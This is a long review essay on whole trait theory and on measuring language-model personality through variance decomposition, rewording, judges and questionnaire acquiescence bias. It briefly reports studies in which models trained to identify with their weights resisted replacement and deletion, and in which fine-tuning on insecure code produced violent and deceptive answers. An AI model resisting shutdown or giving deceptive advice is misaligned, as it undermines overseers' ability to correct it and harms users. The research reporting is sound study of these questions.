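Suppose someone asks why Leo was so loud at the party and a psychologist answers that he is often loud. The answer may help to predict his behaviour at the next party, but it doesn't explain his behaviour at this one. *Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* makes the general objection that psychologists define and measure traits by regularities in behaviour, so using traits to explain those regularities is circular. A state distribution seems to make the problem worse because it is explicitly a record of behaviour, and a record that includes Leo's 7s can't have caused them.

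Whole trait theory avoids circular explanation by treating the explanatory part of a trait, rather than the tally of behaviour, as the cause. Leo may be loud because he expects people to enjoy his jokes. This works only if researchers can detect that expectation without relying on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If they infer it from his loudness, the explanation is circular again.

The definition of a state makes this separation harder. In whole trait theory, a personality state includes feelings and thoughts as well as behaviour, as *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* notes. A nervous feeling can therefore be both part of Greta's momentary neuroticism and one of the mechanisms that produced it. To explain the state, a researcher has to measure something outside it, such as what Greta believed about the director before he arrived.

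One might also object that if mechanisms cause all the behavior, the trait explains nothing, and "whole trait" is merely a generous label. The best reply compares traits to diseases. When a doctor says that a patient is coughing because of tuberculosis, the explanation isn't circular, because the word "tuberculosis" covers the infection as well as its symptoms. Likewise, "because he is extraverted" can be a real though vague explanation if Leo has some mechanism that tends to produce extraverted states. But doctors know that the same bacterium causes tuberculosis in different patients, whereas extraverts may have many different reasons for talking, so the theory still has much to explain.

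*Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* describes two other responses. Some researchers identify traits with the material causes of behaviour, which has proved extremely difficult, and others concede that traits explain nothing. The paper rejects both and argues that traits can explain behaviour without being reducible to such causes. This would give broad traits a larger explanatory role than whole trait theory needs, since Fleeson and Jayawickreme can accept that the distribution itself causes nothing.

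### Could evidence refute the theory?

If Greta is cold to her director one morning, the theory can explain it by saying that she interpreted him differently, had another goal, was tired, or had a random lapse. Almost any behaviour fits a list this open, which makes the theory hard to test. Its fifth point doesn't help, because it is an instruction to find the relevant mechanisms, and an instruction can't be false.

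Defenders of whole trait theory can reply that it makes some general commitments. Jayawickreme, Fleeson and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Dynamics*, say that Big Five states should behave like the product of social-cognitive mechanisms and that such mechanisms should be able to produce them. If changes in people's states were almost entirely rating error, goals and interpretations would have little to explain. Reports from the managers Beckmann and colleagues studied are evidence against that possibility, because most of the within-person variance was shared across related questions. Finding that states hardly varied with situations or goals would also count against the theory.

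Jayawickreme and colleagues support the claim about production with computer simulations by Stephen Read and co-workers from 2010. In these simulations, a neural network with one system for approaching rewards and another for avoiding threats responded to features of situations. It reproduced both the structure of the Big Five and the way behaviour changes from moment to moment. A few motivational mechanisms are therefore enough to generate patterns like those in people, though people may not have these mechanisms, since a different program might have produced similar output.

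Whole trait theory does make these commitments, but they are weak because most rival theories of personality share them. The objection is therefore largely right about the framework as a whole, but it has less force against particular hypotheses within it, such as the claim that wanting to make friends raises state extraversion. A researcher can give some people that goal and compare them with others. If their state extraversion didn't rise, that would count against the hypothesis, though not necessarily against whole trait theory. Support for the theory has to accumulate through similar tests of individual mechanisms.

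### Kindness on request

If a trait is only a frequency, calling someone agreeable means that she often acts kindly. It doesn't follow that she will enjoy acting kindly when asked to, or that a less agreeable person will find it a strain. Both would make sense if the trait also includes mechanisms such as pleasure in helping. In *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, Sointu Leikas tested whether people's trait agreeableness affects how they feel when asked to act agreeably.

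The 74 participants, mostly students at Finnish universities, first filled in a trait questionnaire. They reported their behaviour and feelings four times a day from Monday to Thursday of an ordinary week. The following week, they received a text message each morning asking them to do "something kind, compassionate, or unselfish" when they got the chance. In the third week, the message asked them to do something responsible and careful. Later messages asked whether they had done it yet and how they felt.

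Leikas planned to compare feelings before and after each kind or responsible act, but many participants had already acted before the day's first questionnaire arrived. She therefore compared reports after the act with reports from the ordinary week. Trait agreeableness was more strongly related to feelings after a kind act than in the ordinary week. Its slope for positive feelings was .21 after the act compared with .07 in the ordinary week, and its slope for stress was −.20 compared with −.08. After a kind act, highly agreeable people felt more positive and less stressed than usual, while those low in agreeableness felt about as positive as usual but more stressed.

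The corresponding analysis for conscientiousness found no significant differences. For positive feelings, the change in slope was −.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −.13 to .07, so an effect as large as the .14 for agreeableness is unlikely. The result for stress was also close to zero. Acting responsibly when asked apparently suits people low in conscientiousness about as well as it suits people high in it.

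The agreeableness result would be expected if the trait were more than a frequency, but it has a simpler explanation. Agreeable people also reported behaving more agreeably after the prompt, and the slope of trait agreeableness for self-rated behaviour rose from .15 in the ordinary week to .55 after a kind act. They may have felt better because they did more generous things, rather than because the same good deed was more rewarding for them. This would still suggest that the trait is more than a frequency, since the questionnaire predicted how people reacted to a request better than it predicted how kindly they usually behaved. But it would be evidence about how people respond to a cue rather than how kindness feels to them.

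It is also unclear how specific the prompts' effects were. Participants' average self-rated agreeableness rose from 3.43 on a five-point scale in the ordinary week to 3.60 after a kind act and to 3.58 after a responsible act. Responsible acts are often considerate, so some overlap is natural. But participants may also have rated themselves more favourably after complying with any request, or the later weeks may have differed from the first in some other way. Leikas had no group that went through three ordinary weeks, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

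The results don't fit the idea that acting out of character is tiring. If it were, being kind should have increased tiredness, relative to ordinary weeks, more in less agreeable people than in agreeable people. The estimated difference was in the opposite direction, though not significant. Leikas suggests that external pressure may matter more. According to self-determination theory, doing something because someone else requires it strains people psychologically, and she compares the less agreeable participants to service workers who have to fake friendliness.

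Her study is small, and she did not preregister her analysis plan. She calculated that it had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a change in slope of .15, and studies with so little statistical power tend to overestimate the effects they do detect. Most earlier experiments concerned extraversion, and their participants usually felt better after acting extraverted, whatever their trait level. So far, there is some evidence that agreeableness includes a particular way of reacting to situations that call for kindness, but much less evidence that traits in general make the matching behaviour easier.

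### Rival accounts of traits and processes

Mischel and Shoda also explain behaviour by interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and skills, but they start from the if-then profile rather than the Big Five. In their cognitive-affective theory, these units form a network. A situation's features activate some units, which activate or suppress others until the person acts. People differ in how easily each unit comes to mind and in how the units connect. One child may connect a warning with humiliation and humiliation with anger, while another connects the warning with a chance to put things right. The same network produces both a child's average level of aggression and the way that aggression varies across situations.

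The two theories could therefore agree about every step in Greta's conversation with her director and still disagree about how much a broad trait adds. Mischel and Shoda accept that averages are useful for many purposes, but warn that averaging over situations removes the most distinctive information about a person. Fleeson and Jayawickreme want the mechanisms to explain the broad traits as well. Mischel and Shoda's approach gives a psychologist a richer description, but it requires many observations in each kind of situation and may yield a different list of important situations for each person. At the camp, the children's profiles were only moderately stable even after an average of 167 hours of observation per child.

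Researchers also disagree about whether each broad trait has its own mechanisms. In *Integrating Personality Structure, Personality Process, and Personality Development*, Baumert, Schmitt and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possibilities, correspondence and emergence. If one set of processes, such as a strong response to reward, makes a person talkative, cheerful and assertive but has no such effect on unrelated behaviours, those processes correspond to extraversion. But these behaviours could also occur together without a shared cause. Talkative people might receive more invitations, which cheer them up and give them social practice that makes them more assertive. Extraversion would then emerge from a chain of different processes.

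Whole trait theory is easiest to defend under correspondence, because each trait has its own explanatory part. Under emergence, the mechanisms behind extraversion might also produce agreeableness when combined differently, so it would be less clear where one whole trait ended and another began. Baumert and colleagues treat the choice between correspondence and emergence as an empirical question. Researchers could change a single process and see whether all the behaviours that belong to one trait change together while other behaviours don't. Leikas's prompts didn't isolate any one process, but the rise in agreeableness after responsible acts shows that an intervention aimed at one trait can also affect another.

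Daniel Cervone's account, which Jayawickreme and colleagues summarise, distinguishes more sharply between individuals and populations. He holds that a person's behaviour comes from how their knowledge is organised and how they appraise the situation, whereas the dimensions that psychologists find by comparing people only classify them. The Big Five could then be an excellent way to sort people without corresponding to five things inside any of them. This would explain why the daily ratings of Borkenau and Ostendorf's students fitted the five factors rather poorly when each student was analysed separately.

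A model by Gabriela Blum and colleagues makes more precise predictions. Whereas the regression gives each person a straight line, their model uses an S-shaped curve, since behaviour has a lower and an upper limit. In a simplified version, the chance that someone speaks up in a meeting is

1 / (1 + exp(−(boldness + friendliness of the meeting))).

For a person with a boldness of 0, moving from a hostile meeting at −2 to a friendly one at +2 raises the chance of acting boldly from 12 to 88 per cent. For someone with a boldness of 3, the same move raises it only from 73 to 99 per cent. Blum and colleagues therefore expect people at either extreme of a trait to vary less than people in the middle, and expect very strong situations to make everyone behave alike.

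This prediction could be proven wrong, which is an advantage over the looser frameworks. It is hard to test with self-ratings, though, because a person's ratings have less room to vary when their average is near either end of the scale. A researcher would do better to count something with no practical upper limit, such as the words a person speaks in an hour.

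## What counts as a person, an occasion and a situation in a language model

In an experience-sampling study, it is obvious who the participant is. Maya is the same person in the lecture and at the party, and at the party she remembers the lecture. A language model, a program that continues text, can take part in thousands of conversations at once, and usually none of them contains information from the others. Researchers can sample its behaviour far more often than Maya's, but before they calculate an average or a distribution, they have to decide whose behaviour they are sampling and what counts as one occasion or one situation.

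### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model's weights are the numbers used to compute the probabilities. Developers set them in training, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Two runs of the same prompt therefore differ because of the random draws, not because the model has learned anything in between. Resampling means running a prompt again to see how much the answer varies by chance.

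A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes", with a probability of .60, and "no", with .40. At a temperature of 1 these stay as they are. At 0.5 they become .69 and .31, and at 2 they become .55 and .45. At zero the software always takes the most probable token.

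Most products also place a system prompt before the user's first message. In this text, a company tells the model how to behave, for example as a patient maths tutor. The character a model presents is its persona, whether it appears by default or because a prompt assigns it. The usual default is a helpful assistant, which developers produce by training the model further after it has learned to continue text of all kinds. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use "persona" more strictly, for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that an observer can recognise again in another conversation, so a pirate the model plays for a single joke may not count.

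### What bears the character

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several things "I" might refer to in a model's answer, including the trained model, the running process, all its simultaneous instances together, and a single conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for something close to the conversation, a virtual entity bound to one thread of memory. Personas are also candidates, and the meaning of "within-person" depends on which candidate is chosen.

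| If the person is | Variation within the person includes | Variation between persons includes |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | All personas, prompts and conversations | Differences between trained models |
| The default persona | All conversations with no assigned character | Differences between models' default characters |
| A prompted persona | All conversations under that prompt | Differences between a tutor and a villain on the same weights |
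| One conversation | Changes from turn to turn | Differences between conversations, even under the same prompt |

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to be someone with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona. In 3,473 separate conversations, each model described a working day and filled in an ADHD questionnaire. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores, and the choice of model for 0.3 per cent. These results show large and very steady differences between people if we count each prompted persona as a person. If we count the weights as the person instead, people hardly differ, and almost all the variation is within each one. The persona's share is high partly because the researchers chose very different personas.

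Philosophers have objected to most of the candidates for what counts as a person in a language model. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, Chalmers rejects the trained model because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character describes it. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because several servers may handle one conversation and one server may handle many. A conversation is more unified, because the network produces each token using information it computed for earlier ones, which can include something like a plan. When researchers gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a line ending in "grab it" and had it write a rhyming line, a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model had produced any of the new line. But a conversation may last only a few minutes, so it is a poor unit for studying lasting character. Beckmann and Butlin consider a persona a serious candidate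 because it can recur in any number of conversations.

To measure character, researchers need only something that recurs and whose behaviour they can sample. They don't need to establish where a mind would be if there were one. The default persona of one version of a model, with a fixed system prompt and fixed settings, meets that requirement and is what most users encounter, so here it counts as the person. An occasion is one sampled answer, and a state is the score that answer receives for a trait such as honesty or warmth. A situation is everything in the prompt that ought to affect the answer, including earlier turns of the conversation.

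*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) instead defines the person as an internal representation that becomes active when the model expresses a trait, and that researchers can alter to strengthen or weaken the trait. This is closer to the explanatory part of a trait in whole trait theory than to the distribution of states.

A model's account of what "I" refers to is one more behaviour to measure. A researcher can't use it to decide which unit to treat as the person, because a little training changes the account. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on short dialogues that defined "I" in one of five ways, such as the weights or the running process, but contained no preferences or intentions. Before this training, the models identified an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1 per cent of answers. The rate rose to 70 per cent in versions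 trained to identify with their weights and was zero in versions trained to identify with the running process. Versions that identified with their weights also rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the originals did.

The choice of person is harder when a user tells a model to play a villain. If the person is the weights, the villain's threats count towards the model's own distribution of kindness. If it is the prompted persona, they count towards the villain's. If it is the default persona, the request is a situation, and we score how the assistant handles a request for fiction. This last option treats the model like an actor, whom we wouldn't call dishonest for playing Iago. But the role excuses only what stays inside the story. If the villain's speech contains a working recipe for poison, the assistant has given the user that recipe.

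Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model answered half of a set of evaluation questions with responses such as violent recommendations and deceptive advice, while a version trained on secure code gave no such answers. Nobody had asked the model to play a role, so those answers count as behaviour of the new model's default persona.

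### Wordings, turns and judges

A person can't live through the same moment twice, so when Maya's extraversion differs between two seminars, a psychologist can't tell how much of the difference came from the seminars and how much from chance. A tester can give a language model exactly the same input a hundred times and directly observe the variation due to resampling.

A rewording changes the prompt without changing anything that should affect the answer. "I found a wallet with £50 in it" and "There was £50 in a wallet I found" describe the same situation. Changing £50 to £5,000 creates a different one, because the amount might reasonably affect the advice. A tester who treats a different task as a rewording can overstate the effect of wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes a multiple-choice test given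 in four wordings, where wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the uncertainty in the average score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on until the software cut them off. If Messing had included that version and marked those answers wrong, the share would have been 70 per cent. The fifth version wasn't a rewording, because leaving out the instruction changed the task.

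Behaviour can also change as a conversation gets longer. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral partner. The models' questionnaire answers about themselves hardly changed between turns 6 and 18. But other language models, acting as judges, rated the high-symptom personas 3.5 points lower by the end on a 36-point scale, and the moderate-symptom personas 2.4 points lower. Turn still accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the variance in these ratings. The statistical model estimated a single effect of turn for all personas, so it could not properly represent a decline in some and a slight rise in others.

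Those ratings also vary with the judge. Human participants usually rate their own states, whereas testers often ask a second language model to score the first one's answers. In the long conversations, agreement among the three judges fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18. Five psychologists had rated 20 accounts of a working day to check the judges, and their average ratings agreed closely with the judges' (.95). But those accounts were short, so the check can't show how accurate the judges were after 18 turns.

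### A variance model

The trait, state and error of latent state-trait theory now need more terms. For one answer, leaving the judge aside,

score = overall mean + model + situation + model by situation + rewording + resampling.

If the trait is honesty, the model term is how far one model's long-run average lies above or below that of other models. The situation term is how much more or less honest a situation makes all of them. The model-by-situation term is one model's lasting departure from that common pattern, and corresponds to the if-then profile of a child at the summer camp. In this simple version, the effects of rewording and resampling are specific to each model and situation.

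Suppose the model accounts for 10 per cent of the variance, the situation for 40, the interaction between model and situation for 25, rewording for 10 and resampling for 15. If every model faces the same situation, the situation term moves them all equally, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The other terms add up to 60. The correlation across models between two single answers depends on how many of those terms the answers share.

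| Two single answers from | Shared terms | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, run twice | 10 + 25 + 10 | .75 |
| Two wordings of one situation | 10 + 25 | .58 |
| Two different situations | 10 | .17 |

A researcher who only reruns prompts would find these models very consistent, while one who compares their behavior across situations would find them about as inconsistent as Mischel found people.

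Averaging helps, as it does for people. Suppose a tester uses s situations, w wordings of each and r samples of each wording. The reliability of the ranking of models is then

model / (model + (model by situation + rewording/w + resampling/(w × r)) / s).

With 2 wordings and 5 samples of each, the inner bracket is 25 + 5 + 1.5, or 31.5. With 50 situations, the test uses 500 answers and its reliability is 10 / (10 + 0.63), or about .94. With 5 situations, the reliability is 10 / (10 + 6.3), or about .61. Taking 50 samples of each wording in those 5 situations would also use 500 answers, but it would raise the reliability only to .62, because variation between samples contributes just 1.5 of the 31.5.

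Running one prompt 100 times would be even more misleading. The models' means would correlate at over .99 with their means from another 100 runs of the same prompt, but at only .22 with their means from a different situation.

Ranking models is easier than estimating how honest each one is. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes relative reliability, which applies to rankings, from absolute reliability, which applies to estimates of each model's level. The situation term also counts as error in absolute reliability, because an unusually easy set of situations would make every model look honest. In the example, absolute reliability is .87 with 50 situations and .41 with 5.

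Within one language model, the variance from the situation, model-by-situation, rewording and resampling terms adds up to 90. Running the model at temperature zero would remove the resampling term and leave 75, or five sixths of the variance. Its answers would still form a distribution because it meets different situations, just as a perfectly predictable person would still behave differently at a funeral and at a party.

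This calculation is only approximate, because temperature zero gives the most probable answer, not the average one. If one model would admit a mistake in 51 per cent of samples and another in 99 per cent, both may admit it every time at temperature zero, and the test will miss the difference. The setting also doesn't remove all randomness in practice. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the way servers divide and group their calculations can still change an answer. Messing cites an earlier study in which such effects alone made test accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

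A reliability of .94 also applies only to situations like those in the test. People partly choose their own situations, but a model answers whoever writes to it, so in a test the tester chooses its situations. Suppose a model's warmth is 6 with polite users and 3 with hostile ones. A test with equal numbers of each would report an average of 4.5. If only 5 per cent of actual users are hostile, its average in use is 5.85. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes what users experience. More samples won't correct a poor choice of situations. Messing accepts that his method can't show whether the test items cover what they should. The company that runs a model could draw situations from real conversations, which would be the closest equivalent to experience sampling.

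### Measured shares

Haase and colleagues measured the shares for three of these sources. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, using 10 prompts and taking 100 samples of each. They counted the ideas and scored their originality with an automated system.

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model by prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
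| Resampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Resampling accounted for three times as much of the variance in the number of ideas as in their originality, so no single figure describes how random language models are. The 36.4 per cent attributed to prompts overstates the effect of rewording alone, because only four of the ten prompts made small changes such as spelling errors. Others told the model to reason before answering or to act as a highly creative person. Every prompt also concerned a plastic bottle, so the 40.9 per cent attributed to the model combines general originality with any particular skill with bottles. We can't use it to predict how original a model would be with another object.

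In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) used far more items. Ten models rated more than 100,000 words five times on each of 14 qualities, such as how exciting or how moral a word is. The models' shared judgements of the words accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variance. Each model's own reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9 per cent on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 per cent for its association with gender. These reactions weren't just chance, because a model's peculiarities on one quality were better predicted by its own peculiarities on the other qualities than by those of other models.

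Kriegmair and Wulff use "trait" for what all models agree on about a word, which corresponds to the situation term above. They use "bias" for a model's tendency to rate everything higher or lower, which corresponds to the model term. A tendency to choose high numbers is a response habit, but if a model is more honest than others in every situation, the same term measures what most people mean by character. Whether an average difference is bias or character therefore depends on what the scores record. Rating the word "theft" is also very different from deciding whether to help with a theft, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these reactions predict other behaviour.

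Judges can disagree widely about the same text. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with analysts on qualities such as sentiment and integrity, all at temperature zero. On average, differences between transcripts accounted for 34.4 per cent of the variance, differences between the models' average scores for 33.4 per cent, and the remaining disagreement about particular transcripts for 32.2 per cent. The models' rankings correlated at .85 for sentiment but only .32 for integrity, which is discouraging for the use of models to judge character.

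Averaging several judges gives more reliable rankings than levels. With those average shares, one judge ranks transcripts with a reliability of 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2), or .52, and seven judges together reach .88. For absolute levels, the figures are .34 and .79. Boustanifar and Mansouri's seven models together reached .80 for rankings on ten of the thirteen measures, but for levels on only five.

The choice of judge can also be the largest source of uncertainty in a safety test's average score. Messing analysed 141 answers from AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models respond safely to dangerous requests. Differences among the three judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the uncertainty in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7 per cent. Wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with the 10.6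 per cent that Haase and colleagues found for single answers, because averaging removes most of the resampling noise.

Collecting more answers reduces the noise from resampling but not the error from a judge's leniency, which affects every answer. Messing estimated that using three wordings and three judges would halve the typical error at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the cost. His analysis does not estimate whether a judge favours particular models, which would raise those models' scores in every situation and so look just like better character.

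### Personality as a distribution over repeated runs

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose defining a model's personality as the statistical distribution of its output over many runs, which they describe by its mean and variance. They call this the Ecological Distribution-based Personality Definition. They add that the distribution depends on context and differs between models.

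Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek and two smaller models Chinese versions of a Big Five questionnaire and a type questionnaire, along with reworded variants, and ran each 100 times. On the original Big Five questionnaire, score variances ranged from 1.4 for GPT-4o's conscientiousness to 11.9 for the neuroticism of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models. Sixty people took the same questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, and their two sets of scores correlated at .72 to .93. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models are much less stable than people.

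Their comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because a correlation between people and a variance within one model are different quantities. They assume each person's variance is close to zero, but the correlations imply that it is larger. The human correlation for extraversion was .889. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, which is plausible for a scale from 12 to 60, the variance within one person would be about (1 − .889) × 64, or 7.1. The models' variances for extraversion were 5.1, 5.1, 5.9 and 10.6. With that standard deviation, three of the four models were steadier than the people.

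The distributions also have problems. Wang and colleagues report that they fixed the random seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random draws. With the same seed, prompt and settings, a model should give nearly the same answers every time, so it is unclear where the variation came from. They also say that the scores follow a bell curve, but they drew the curve in a spreadsheet from the mean and standard deviation alone, which produces a bell curve whatever the data look like.

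The proposal is right that a mean alone is an incomplete description. But it adopts the form of Fleeson's density distribution without the most important part, the varied real-life situations in which his participants reported their states. Repeating a questionnaire is more like asking Leo the same questions a hundred times in one afternoon and wiping his memory after each time. In the invented example, the resulting spread would account for only a sixth of the model's variance. *PTCBENCH* (2026) suggests that leaving out situations matters in practice. Its models' trait scores barely changed across five runs under neutral conditions, but they shifted when the prompt described a location or an event. A useful definition would require sampling situations first and then repeating the questionnaire within each one.

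It is less clear whether the variation from resampling should count as variation in a state. A user who gets a curt answer by chance has still received a curt answer, so this variation differs from ordinary measurement error, such as a participant tapping the wrong number, where the record misstates what happened. The amount of variation also depends on temperature, a setting the operator controls, so an operator can make a model look moodier by changing it. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the spread of questionnaire answers was fairly steady at temperatures up to 0.5 and unstable above that.

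A state such as irritability usually affects several things a person does over the next few minutes, and latent state-trait theory uses this to tell states from error. The same test works for a model. If a random draw produces a curt opening and the next ten answers are also curt, the conversation has entered something like a state. If the next answer is instead as likely to be friendly as in any other conversation, the curtness was a single event.

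In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' long conversations, differences between conversations that lasted across turns accounted for 5.5 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores, and about 2.6 per cent remained unexplained. This suggests that roughly two thirds of the leftover variation persisted within a conversation. The share due to the conversation itself is probably lower, because their statistical model had no term for a particular model playing a particular persona unusually strongly, and such differences would also last across turns. Until someone separates these differences from the effects of the conversation, "state" is a reasonable name for variation that persists through a conversation, and "sampling variation" is a better name for the rest.

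## What questionnaire averages say about a language model

Many claims about the personality of language models rest on questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. A researcher sends the model a statement such as "I worry about things" and asks for a number from 1 to 5. Each statement usually goes into a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed for neuroticism, which means that agreeing with it raises the score, while "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing lowers it. The researcher subtracts each answer to a reverse-keyed statement from 6 and averages all the answers, as for a person.

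This average measures a trait only if answers to the items agree because of the items' content. The score should also stay much the same when the wording changes, and models with high scores should behave differently from models with low ones. People's scores meet the last condition reasonably well, since they correlate moderately with averaged states.

### A habit of agreeing

Suppose four people fill in a neuroticism questionnaire in which half the items are reverse-keyed. One is a worrier and one is calm. The other two ignore the content of the items, and one always answers 4 while the other always answers 2.

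| Respondent | Forward items | Reverse items, as answered | Score from forward items | Score from reverse items | Score from all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Always answers 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The respondent who always answers 4 is indistinguishable from the worrier on the forward items alone, but looks calm on the reverse items alone.

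Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this difference to test 56 models, 10 proprietary and 46 with openly available weights. Each model answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire at temperature zero, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

Let t be a respondent's trait level and h the respondent's habit of answering high or low. The average answer to forward items is t + h, and the average answer to reverse items, before rescoring, is 6 − t + h. If respondents differ mainly in t, those with a high forward average will have a low reverse average, so the two averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in h, the correlation will be positive. With enough items to make random noise negligible, the correlation ρ is (H − T) / (H + T), where H and T are the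 variances of h and t. The habit's share of the variance is therefore (1 + ρ) / 2.

| Trait | Correlation across 56 models | Correlation across 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | .64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | .81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | .61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | .68 | −.82 |

For neuroticism, the share due to the habit of choosing higher numbers is (1 + .68) / 2, or 84 per cent, in models and 9 per cent in people. Across all five traits, it is 81 to 90 per cent in models and 9 to 16 per cent in people. So when two models score differently on forward-keyed items, the most likely reason is that one tends to choose higher numbers.

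These shares describe differences between models, so they would not reveal a trait that all models had to the same degree. But most models' estimated trait levels were close to the middle of the scale. Five models gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out only lowered the correlations to between .55 and .74. Misread negations do not explain the correlations either, since dropping the reverse items that contained negations hardly changed Meyer and colleagues' results.

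The models' bias is also broader than the one psychologists have found in people, who tend to agree with assertions whatever their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10 per cent for this human tendency. Some models in the 2026 study leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so training them to please users can't be the whole explanation.

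The results may be less damaging for the most capable models. Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, bias varied little with size. The proprietary models were less biased. Their bias was about as strong as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as strong for openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to show whether their remaining differences reflect traits.

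### How the habit inflates reliability

Psychologists usually calculate Cronbach's alpha to check whether items agree. Alpha is the Spearman-Brown formula with items in place of occasions. Ten items that correlate at .61 on average have an alpha of 6.1 / 6.49, or .94, which most psychologists would consider excellent.

That .61 is the average correlation Meyer and colleagues found on questionnaires with almost no reverse-keyed items. On balanced questionnaires, the average fell to about zero, because after rescoring the habit makes items keyed the same way agree and items keyed in opposite ways disagree, and the two effects cancel. Across 29 measures of personality and risk-taking, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with how well the items agreed at −.95 in models and −.41 in people. A high alpha for a model may therefore reflect the balance of the questionnaire more than the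 model.

Some of the 29 measures were gambling tasks in which the model chose between options A and B. A model that tends to choose B whatever the odds will look reckless if B is always the risky option. Much of psychology counts such tasks as behaviour, but they share the questionnaire's weakness unless the researcher varies which option is risky.

Balancing the items removes the habit from a model's average, as the last column of the first table shows. But it can't create a trait the model lacks, or correct the answers of a model that responds to the items' content but describes itself wrongly.

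### Rewording and recognisable items

*FATE-5* (2026) recommends using several questionnaires and also scoring dialogue, because a model's scores can change with the wording and response format, and its training data may include the questionnaire. A model trained on a questionnaire can give consistent answers to it even if its behavior is inconsistent.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested how easily models recognise what an item measures, using Big Five questionnaires and questionnaires about ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. Models scored .69 to .83 at matching items to the right trait or value, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken matches. An item's wording can make the match easy, as when an item about agreeableness contains the word "forgiving".

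The researchers then rewrote the items to remove such clues, for example replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49 per cent of the variance in a model's answers to the original Big Five questionnaire and 24 per cent after the rewriting, compared with about 9 per cent expected by chance. The drop for values was smaller, from 53 to 43 per cent, and not statistically significant. Much of the agreement among Big Five items therefore depends on obvious wording. However, a less obvious item may be a worse measure of the trait, which would lower agreement even if recognition played no part.

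Some questionnaire scores survive rewording. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, built two scales from the ways models' answers differ. One measures whether a model claims distress, loss of control and similar states that developers train assistants to disclaim. The other measures whether it claims warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Across 41 models, three versions of the scales with no text in common correlated at .84, and scores from the same items eight months apart correlated at .93.

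A habit of agreeing could explain part of that stability, since only 4 of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed. But a habit alone would make the two scales correlate strongly, and across versions they correlated at only .27, so the scales evidently measure something more specific. Plisiecki and colleagues attribute it to the training that produces the assistant persona. Scores for warmth and meaning rose in 62 of the 67 models they compared before and after this training. This is good evidence that self-reports can reflect how developers have taught a model to describe itself, but it does not show that a model with a high warmth score treats users more warmly.

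### From self-report to behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 models. The models filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuit of goals. They then did four tasks:

- In a card game, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. Turning over more cards counted as taking more risk.
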